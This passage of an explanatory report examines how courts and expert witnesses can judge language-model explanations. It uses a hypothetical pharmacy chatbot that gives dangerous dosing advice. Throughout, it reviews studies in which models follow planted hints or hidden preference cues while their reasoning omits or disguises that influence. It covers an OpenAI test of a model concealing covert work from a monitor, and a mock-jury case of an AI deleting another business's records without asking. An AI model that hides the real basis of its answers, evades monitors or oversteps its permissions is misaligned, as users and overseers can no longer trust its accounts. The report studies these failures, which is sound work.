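| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, main count | Acknowledged, second count |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
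| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint probably shows why. A chain of thought can mention the professor but then justify the same answer on other grounds. It would pass a search for phrases, but a stricter reader may decide that it still leaves out the professor's influence.

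DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent on Young's main count, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two studies. An expert who told a jury that either number was the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 discloses its reasons would overstate what is known. Some of the cases counted as influenced by a hint may also be spurious, because almost any added text can change an uncertain answer, and some answers would match the hint by chance.

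### Hidden reasoning and looked-up records

The customer usually sees the reply but not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, again on 12 models with public weights. Only the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 55.4 percent of them, only the reply did in 0.5 percent, neither did in 11.8 percent, and both did in the remaining cases, about a third. A lawyer who obtains only the messages the customer saw could therefore miss the best available evidence of an influence on the answer.

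The pharmacy's chatbot might also look up the customer's records with a tool, so the decisive information never appears in anyone's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 15 models with public weights. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Either the user's message or a tool that returns the same text indicates that the user is liberal or conservative. Sometimes the text states the preference outright, and sometimes the model has to infer it from emails or browsing history.

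Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the answer followed the preference. All 15 models recorded the decision more often when the information came in the user's message than when it came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it more often for stated preferences than for inferred ones. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often.

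The number that matters to an investigator is how often an answer follows the preference without any record of the decision:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of those record the decision, 30 percent of all answers follow the preference without recording the decision. Checking for a recorded decision is a stricter test than checking whether the chain of thought mentions the preference at all. The test also relies on another model to judge the text. A second judging model found higher rates of recorded decisions for all 15 models, although the main pattern held.

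OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, contains the newest measurements on a leading commercial model. One test, which resembles the pharmacy case, adds a patient's own opinion to a health question, and a second model tries to tell from the chain of thought whether the opinion influenced the answer. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but the chain of thought tended to give what looked like an independent medical rationale. The second model was worse at detecting the influence in Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when their chains of thought were equally long. Yet Astra's visible answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. For this model and this kind of question, the visible answer may have become a better place than the chain of thought to look for the opinion's influence, the reverse of the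 pattern in the models with public weights.

### When a model needs the written steps

The argument for relying on chains of thought is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in the single pass through its layers that produces each token. A long calculation may need intermediate results, which the model can write down and use later. If the model cannot reach the answer without writing them down, the text must contain some of the information that produced the answer.

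Researchers can test this by interfering with the text. They cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied greatly by task, according to Young. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain why several tests are necessary:

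- The model may have settled on its answer first and written a justification for it. Planted hints can expose this.
- Writing the steps may give the model room to compute although the words do not describe the computation. Shortening or corrupting the text tests for this.
- The exact wording may carry a hidden code. Rewording the text without changing its meaning should then make performance drop.

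They found that no leading developer publishes results for the full set.

OpenAI ran a demanding version of the test on Astra. Astra had to do a programming job while secretly solving a maths problem hard enough to need written reasoning, and hide the numerical answer in its code. It could solve the problems, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. This is good evidence that Astra's written reasoning reveals a substantial part of what it is working on when the task is hard.

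The threshold for a hard problem is rising quickly, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra does competition maths with no written steps. Astra succeeded half the time on problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

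The argument helps little with the pharmacy's chatbot, because a model can produce "double the next dose" without writing out any steps. It would apply better to a chatbot that had calculated a dose from the patient's weight, kidney function and earlier prescriptions. If an arithmetic error in the third line carried through to the final dose, that would be strong evidence of where the answer went wrong, and an expert could correct the line and let the model continue.

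### Explanations after the fact

An explanation can also be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on this basis. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guesses how the first would judge a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

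gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 30 percent of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

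Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Someone who had only the first explanation would have wrongly believed that the model followed that principle.

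An expert witness can sometimes test a particular explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to name an edit to the input that would change its answer, then makes the edit and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's explanation is that it would have advised against doubling the dose if the customer had mentioned a heart condition. The expert can add the heart condition to the customer's message and run the new message many times to see whether the advice changes.

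Explanations do much worse when the real influence is a bad reason. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told small models that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was correct. The three models in the main analysis then gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Each model had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four models tested mentioned the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The contrast with Mayne and colleagues is understandable, because a patient's age is a legitimate part of an ordinary medical explanation, while deference to an unnamed expert may not look like a reason for the answer. The three models in Eftekharizadeh's main analysis were also far smaller than the leading models in the other study, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights.

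### The standard in *What Would Falsify It?*

When a model's explanation omits a known influence on its answer, the transcript doesn't show whether that influence played no part in writing the explanation or affected the text without being named. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models and proposed a standard for claims, based on such internal evidence, that an explanation draws on the real cause of the answer.

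The standard pairs each favourable result with a control that resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause in question. Only the excess counts:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

A few components may account for most of an effect only because they matter for writing any text, so the control is a set of equally important components of the same type. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run may change the explanation, but activations from an unrelated run might change it just as much. A pattern of activity may be found that can be used to predict which option the expert favoured. The model might not use that information, so the control is a pattern fitted in the same way after shuffling the labels.

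Shuffling the labels revealed the most persuasive false result. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern that identified the favoured option very accurately, and changing it shifted the explanation more than changing a random pattern of similar shape did. But a pattern fitted to shuffled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the effect had nothing to do with which option the expert had favoured. In the three main models, none of the three kinds of evidence passed its control. The fourth model passed on one measure, but that result is in doubt because the real and control interventions changed the model's activity by different amounts.

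A failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because the explanation might still draw on the real cause by a route the experiment did not test. The standard also requires researchers to settle their method before they see the final test data, and to run that test once. This is one researcher's proposal and no professional body has adopted it, but a judge could use it to question an expert who says that a model's explanation matches its internal activity. The expert should be able to name the control and say how much of the effect remained after subtracting it.

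### Asking a model about its internal state

Researchers usually have no independent answer against which to check a model's report of its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state himself. He recorded a Claude model's activations in response to a request about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

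Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept about 20 percent of the time at the best setting. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The same patterns did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so the injections were not simply making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the concept, and warns that the rest of the model's account, such as descriptions of how the injection felt, may be made up.

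Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a court would ask. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model can draw on its earlier activations rather than just reread the transcript. It also means that a researcher with access to the activations can make the model give a sincere-sounding account of an intention it never had.

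Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour and found signs that it used information unavailable from the behaviour alone. Also in 2025, Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected into a model, roughly enough to pick one out of three equally likely options. They found that some of this signal is hidden, so ordinary questioning may underestimate it.

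None of these experiments involved asking a model why it had given a customer a harmful answer. They show that some of a model's reports about itself are based on its internal processes, but a court could not use them to tell which ones.

### A reason or an apology in the chat log

Suppose the customer wrote to the chatbot the next day, and it replied, "I'm sorry, I misread the leaflet for your medicine." An expert can start by checking the records to see whether the pharmacy's system gave the model the leaflet. If it didn't, the explanation is false. If it did, the model may have misread the leaflet, but the apology is weak evidence that it did. The expert should also check whether the same model wrote both messages, because the pharmacy may have updated the chatbot overnight. Developers can misjudge this kind of evidence too, and Anthropic has withdrawn a claim that relied on a model's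 stated beliefs.

A chain of thought from before the harmful reply deserves more attention, provided it is the original text. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold the original, including the risk that competitors will train models on it. The log may contain only a summary, or nothing. According to OpenAI, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing when the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks. If the expert reads in the text that the pharmacy's instructions call for doubling a missed dose, they can remove that instruction and rerun the conversation to test whether it affected the reply. If the instructions do not appear in the text, that is weak evidence that they played no part.

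The expert can also test the apology. The expert edits the transcript so that the chatbot's first reply correctly tells the customer not to double the dose, keeps the customer's complaint as close to the original as possible, and runs the second day's exchange a few hundred times. If the chatbot still apologises and claims to have misread the leaflet, the expert can tell the jury that a complaint is enough to produce those words, whether or not there was a mistake.

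## Studies of how lay people understand language models and explanations of them

Most jurors who hear such testimony will have used a chatbot. By the summer of 2026, 72 percent of US adults had tried at least one major AI tool, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Jurors will fit what the expert tells them into the ideas they already have about how chatbots work, many of which are wrong.

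### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when somebody asks it a question. Punya Mishra, an education scholar, analysed their public data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The largest group, 45 percent, thought the system looks up the exact answer in a database. The answer Mishra counts as correct, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28 percent. Another 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent believed a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better: 27 percent chose word-guessing and 44 percent chose the database. Asked how these systems learn to write, 33 percent said programmers wrote down rules.

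A juror who thinks the model works from a database or a script will look for the fault in the wrong place. In the pharmacy case, that juror would expect to find a wrong entry about missed doses, an employee who typed it in, and a simple correction that nobody made. An expert who starts with probabilities and never says that no such entry exists may not correct this belief.

The survey is a little unfair to its respondents. Some products add a search tool, so "it looks things up" can fairly describe the product, though not the model. The four options also did not include the view that a chatbot understands the question.

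In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" in their own words, and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). One participant described "a librarian that can recite information about every book on the shelves". The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34 percent during that time. Comparisons with teachers and friends became more common, while those with computers and search engines became less common.

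Smaller studies suggest that two people can interpret the same reply in opposite ways. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants saw flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them, while others insisted that the system was only predicting text. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study of nonsensical replies by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025). People with a computing background or long experience of language models treated the replies as errors, while novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord and found them uncanny. On a jury, the more experienced group might see the advice to double the dose as a malfunction, while novices might see it as misconduct by the chatbot.

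### Why a plain explanation is hard to give

People usually explain an unfamiliar machine by comparing it with a familiar one, but no everyday object works like a language model. A calculator does arithmetic, but it gives the same answer every time. A library contains a lot of text, but a librarian can point to the page an answer came from. A colleague can answer a new question in good English, but usually has a reason for the answer. Cheng and colleagues found 20 groups of comparisons, and none covered much more than a tenth of the responses, which is roughly what we would expect if no comparison fits well.

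The available words also cause confusion, because most of them describe people. Engineers write that a model learns, pays attention and hallucinates. In the Searchlight survey, only 51 percent knew that "hallucinate" means to state something false as if it were true. Another 21 percent thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, reports that such human-like language has become more common in computer-science papers and that news coverage amplifies it.

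In court, such words can suggest that an AI has motives. The jury consultant Liz Babbitt and the AI trainer and expert witness Devon Madon warn that jurors may ask whether an AI "knew" it should not copy protected works or "chose" to infringe (Babbitt and Madon (2025), *Demystifying Generative AI for the Modern Juror*). A witness who says the pharmacy's chatbot decided to ignore the leaflet makes the chatbot sound reckless and leaves out what the pharmacy did.

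A Princeton experiment tested how much such descriptions change people's beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults without AI expertise to one of four groups. Three groups watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the others. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and it appeared again in a second sample of 604 people nine months later.

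The companion video raised ratings modestly, and most participants gave low ratings for emotions whichever video they saw. The result for the machine video is more discouraging for an expert, because it spent a few minutes explaining how a model generates text, yet its viewers rated the model's mental capacities about as highly as people who had watched no video. The companion video was also only a few minutes long.

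Telling the listener the literal truth doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert testifies, correctly, that "double" had a 73 percent chance of coming next. The customer wants to know why the dangerous word was more likely, and the expert could go through the numbers in every layer without mentioning medicine.

People may not find a model's written reasoning helpful, even when it is in English. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates a model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Some also saw the model's chain of thought or a summary of it. Participants rated these the least helpful kinds of explanation for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

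*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that users understood statements about what would have changed the outcome less well than lists of the features that had counted. But-for causation requires such statements, but an expert shouldn't assume that lay people will find them easy to follow. They may be easier to grasp when they concern a single sentence deleted from a chatbot's instructions, since loan applications have many numerical features.

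### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. Rozenblit and Keil documented this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a later study in which Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI. After reading explanations of an AI system's decisions, people felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

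One cause may be that people extend a simple explanation of one decision to the whole system. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) traces this risk to the same illusion. If an expert shows that one sentence in the pharmacy's instructions changed one reply, jurors may believe they now know how the chatbot treats instructions in general.

The 2026 Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults shows that people's confidence in their understanding of AI can exceed their knowledge. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024, but respondents scored an average of 48 percent when judging whether 12 statements were accurate. Daily AI users averaged 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

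Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.* reports that people in the late-2024 wave, which had eight statements, could also answer "not sure". If the 2026 wave kept that option, 48 percent is better than guessing. The comparison between daily users and everyone else does not depend on whether it did, and it suggests that a juror's experience with chatbots is a poor guide to what the juror knows about them.

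Scientifically correct explainer videos can also lead learners to overestimate what they have understood, according to research cited in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025). In the Princeton experiment, people who had watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of language models than people who had watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7). The three videos described language models quite differently, so the extra confidence can't have come from learning the one correct view.

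*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) adds that people mistake the feeling of understanding a system for the ability to intervene in it. If jurors make the same mistake about a defendant's abilities, a clear account of how the chatbot went wrong could persuade them that the pharmacy could easily have prevented the error. That is a guess about jurors, but lawyers can check it before trial. They can give the explanation to a few lay people and ask them to predict what the chatbot would have done if the customer had worded the question differently, rather than ask whether the explanation was clear.

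### Autocomplete, the well-read student and the black box

An analogy can change what people think should be done. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people read about crime as either a virus infecting a city or a beast preying on it. Those who read about a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment. A lawyer explaining a language model therefore has a reason to choose the analogy that suits the client.

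People usually explain language models to beginners by comparing them to autocomplete. In *Decoding Large Language Models and Generative AI for the Jury* (2025), a podcast from the trial consulting firm IMS, Babbitt calls language models "next best word guessers" and Madon compares them to predictive text on a phone. The analogy correctly describes how the model produces text, and it helps people see why a fluent answer can be false. Lin objects that it describes only the first stage of training and leaves out the product, including the tools and databases that businesses connect to the model. In one test of genetics questions that Lin cites, a model that still predicted the next word but was connected to a scientific database scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

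In the pharmacy case, comparing the chatbot to autocomplete mostly helps the customer, whose lawyer can ask who would let a phone keyboard advise on medicine. The pharmacy can use the same comparison to argue that a system that guesses words will always make mistakes. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because people chose the chatbot's standing instructions, the documents it could consult and its sampling settings, and different choices might have made the mistake rarer.

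Babbitt and Madon use the well-read student analogy for the defence in an imagined copyright case, comparing the model to an art student in a museum. The student studies thousands of masterworks, learns how Impressionists use brushstrokes and then paints something of her own. The analogy corrects the belief that a model works like a database, since most of what a model writes recombines patterns from many sources. But models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, which is often what copyright claimants object to, and the analogy makes such copying seem unlikely. A student also keeps learning as she works, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. If the pharmacy's chatbot gave a customer bad advice on Monday, it would not have learned from the mistake by Tuesday unless somebody changed the system.

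The analogy also likens the model to a human mind, a comparison Babbitt and Madon want jurors to avoid. In their article, they insist that a model is no more aware than a calculator, but then ask jurors to picture a young woman before a blank canvas. In the podcast, they also call language models massive libraries, which suggests stored copies and would help the other side in the same copyright case. To their credit, they warn that the boundary between education and persuasion needs "constant vigilance".

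In an injury case, the student is riskier for the defence because everyone knows that a pharmacy should not leave a student alone to advise on doses, and the customer's lawyer will point this out. Jurors may still sympathise with her as a conscientious beginner who made an honest mistake, and they may direct some of their blame at her instead of the pharmacy.

Calling the model a black box correctly conveys that there is no complete explanation of its outputs, but it wrongly suggests that rerunning the system or reading the pharmacy's test records would reveal nothing useful. A defendant can use the phrase to argue that nobody could have foreseen the reply. Yet Babbitt and Madon worry about the "black box conspiracy", the belief that a company has deliberately hidden a harmful algorithm. Half the respondents in the 2026 Rutgers survey were worried about AI and 30 percent were angry about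 it, so jurors may take a defendant's claim that the system is a black box as an admission of secrecy.

Lin instead proposes describing the whole product and what it can reliably do. In the pharmacy case, an expert might tell the jury: "The pharmacy's system sends the customer's question, together with the pharmacy's own instructions, to a program that writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Nobody wrote a rule about missed doses into it. The same question can get a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next, and the pharmacy could have measured how often." This is a few sentences longer than an analogy, and Lin did not test it on listeners, but the other side's expert can check each sentence. The last sentence goes beyond teaching the jury how such systems work and needs evidence about this particular system.

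### Whether explanations improve judgement or only raise trust

In 2021, before chatbots became common, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues later found that language models' explanations likewise increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Palod and colleagues, who review this work, also cite a study relevant to the tests with planted hints. In it, Sharma and colleagues found that users who saw only one explanation trusted an unfaithful one as much as a faithful one.

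Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it picked, which users normally don't see. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Across several experiments, 301 participants saw the questions and the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

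To measure how far confidence departs from accuracy, the researchers sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average confidence in group m − share correct in group m|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. If people are 90 percent confident in every answer and 60 percent of the answers are right, the error is 30 percentage points. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

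A second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people reading their explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers.

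Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of the model's confidence. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this measure with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference.

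The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models got right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Current models would answer most of these questions correctly, so people would less often be wrong to trust them. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on the readers, and it should concern anyone who plans to show a jury a chatbot's long explanation of its own behavior.

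Newer studies mostly agree that explanations raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants looked at charts explaining an AI's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised both their sense of understanding and their trust, and the two increases were correlated. Both measures were self-reported, so they cannot show whether the trust was deserved.

Palod and colleagues did measure this. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that each group accepted follows from the other published figures:

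| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their data only partly support this. The chain of thought seems to have helped somewhat, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by 2. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47 percent, against 41 to 44 percent in the others), though differences of a few points mean little with groups this small. The one-sided argument had the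 worst results when the answer was wrong, and it is the closest to what a paid expert provides.

### Explanations that have helped

Telling people how uncertain an answer is can help them judge it. Steyvers and colleagues had language models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

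They did not choose more correct answers themselves, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A juror has an easier task, since recognising that an opinion is weak may be enough to reject it. An expert in the pharmacy case could say that she is sure how often the chatbot gave the dangerous advice in her tests but unsure which components were responsible.

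Reading arguments against an answer as well as for it also seems to help people judge it. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read both accepted 47 percent of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any condition, and were no more reluctant to accept right ones. Cross-examination and an opposing expert might have a similar effect at trial. But the participants read both arguments together, while jurors may hear them days apart and from witnesses of unequal skill.

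Lin describes two trials with doctors that support the same conclusion. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the second, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of both assessments. Doctors were 82 to 85 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources.

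Explaining the mechanism helped people resist chatbot answers that contradicted themselves. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked participants factual questions and showed them answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Some answers were contradictory, such as one stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Across all groups, participants went along with 85 percent of the consistent answers and 62 percent of the contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video went along with 57 percent of the contradictory ones. However, they did not rely on Theta any less overall than the other groups, and no group was good at spotting wrong answers that were consistent.

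Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on incorrect answers that contained inconsistencies or came with sources. An expert could use this by explaining how a model samples its words, then showing the jury two replies from the pharmacy's chatbot to the same message, one safe and one dangerous. The contradictions in these experiments were within a single reply, but two conflicting replies side by side should be at least as easy to notice.

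## Mock-jury experiments on fault and AI evidence

A jury must decide whether anyone was at fault, and sometimes how to divide the fault among several parties, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer only has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers study jury decisions by asking participants, called mock jurors, to decide an invented case as if they were on a jury.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

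In US tort law, a program can't be a defendant or pay compensation, so a real verdict assigns it no share of fault. The verdict doesn't show whether jurors blamed the AI or which party ended up with that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let 199 US adults blame the AI and then took that option away.

Participants first learned simplified tests for breach, but-for causation and foreseeability, and an action had to meet all three to count as fault. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, all involving a loss of $100,000:

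- A fan clones an influencer's voice for fake kidnapping recordings, using an AI system and other software. A scammer uses one of the recordings to get money from her husband.
- A man with a kidney condition gets an AI diet plan from a friend, who suggests adding a weekly fast. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later gives long excerpts to strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
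- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes another shop's records from the server the two businesses share.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money and divided the fault again.

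Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants gave the AI some fault in 40 percent of judgements about the novel, 37 percent about the deleted records, 16 percent about the kidnapping and 10 percent about the diet. This pattern makes sense because the researchers wrote the novel and deleted-records cases so that the company's product contributed to the harm, and the other two so that it did not. Participants who thought the AI systems they use can plan or feel pain gave the AI hardly any more fault than others did (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero).

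One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the deleted records because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave the AI 35 percent and said that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers wanted to know who received the AI's share in the second phase. For the novel, three participants had initially assigned 10 percent of the fault to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. The table shows two benchmarks for reassigning the AI's 15 percent and what the three participants did. The last column gives the author's compensation under comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's own share of the fault.

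| | Author | Company | Editor | Author receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Benchmark: all three scale up in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | $88,200 |
| One participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| A third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The proportional benchmark comes from a simple formula:

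expected share = 100 × first share / (100 − AI's share)

Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the victim's or the user's share of the fault exceeds the benchmark by more than a small tolerance. Of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73 percent) showed leakage against the first benchmark: 23 to the victim alone, 31 to the user alone and 17 to both. Against the proportional benchmark, 26 of 95 (27 percent) did. This second count excludes two judgements that had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale up.

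The range from 27 to 73 percent therefore reflects two views of how much the company should absorb, not a margin of error. A participant who scaled up everyone's share proportionally, like the second one in the table, has leaked blame by the first benchmark but not by the proportional one. Both views have support in law. An employer takes on all of an employee's share of fault, but when one wrongdoer is bankrupt or immune, American courts and statutes usually divide the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors shift blame towards victims and users, since participants who scaled proportionally may only have wanted the numbers to add up to 100.

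Even the lower figure may be too high. The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some participants may have changed their minds for other reasons. Both percentages include only judgements that had blamed the AI. Of all 389 usable judgements, 18 percent showed leakage by the first benchmark and 7 percent by the second.

The customer in the pharmacy case is both the user and the victim. Any blame that jurors shift away from the chatbot would therefore fall on the customer, unless they assign it to the pharmacy or the model's supplier.

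The experiment also gives some idea of what jurors base fault on. Participants said whether each party had contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. When these answers ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the other in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. An expert could address all three questions through behaviour and process testimony, without explaining the model's internals. But participants didn't have to weigh evidence on these questions, because the researchers supplied the answers. In the server case, for example, they wrote that the company "could have easily built" a feature that asks before deleting files, which experts might dispute at a trial.

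The third phase tested whether jurors adjust their findings to get the financial result they want. Some legal rules have a threshold, such as denying the victim any compensation once their share of the fault reaches 50 percent. After learning such a rule, participants crossed its threshold in 10 of 258 judgements (3.9 percent). Those who learned only rules without thresholds crossed the same points in 3 of 131 (2.3 percent). None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they moved findings in the victim's favour by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

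Nguyen and colleagues report that participants who crossed a threshold did not mention the rule when they explained the change. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent and repeated their earlier reasons. Another raised the company's share from 10 percent to the threshold of 51 and justified it with an assumption that was not in the case description. There were only seven such explanations, but they resemble those of the language models that followed a planted hint and then gave a different reason for their answer.

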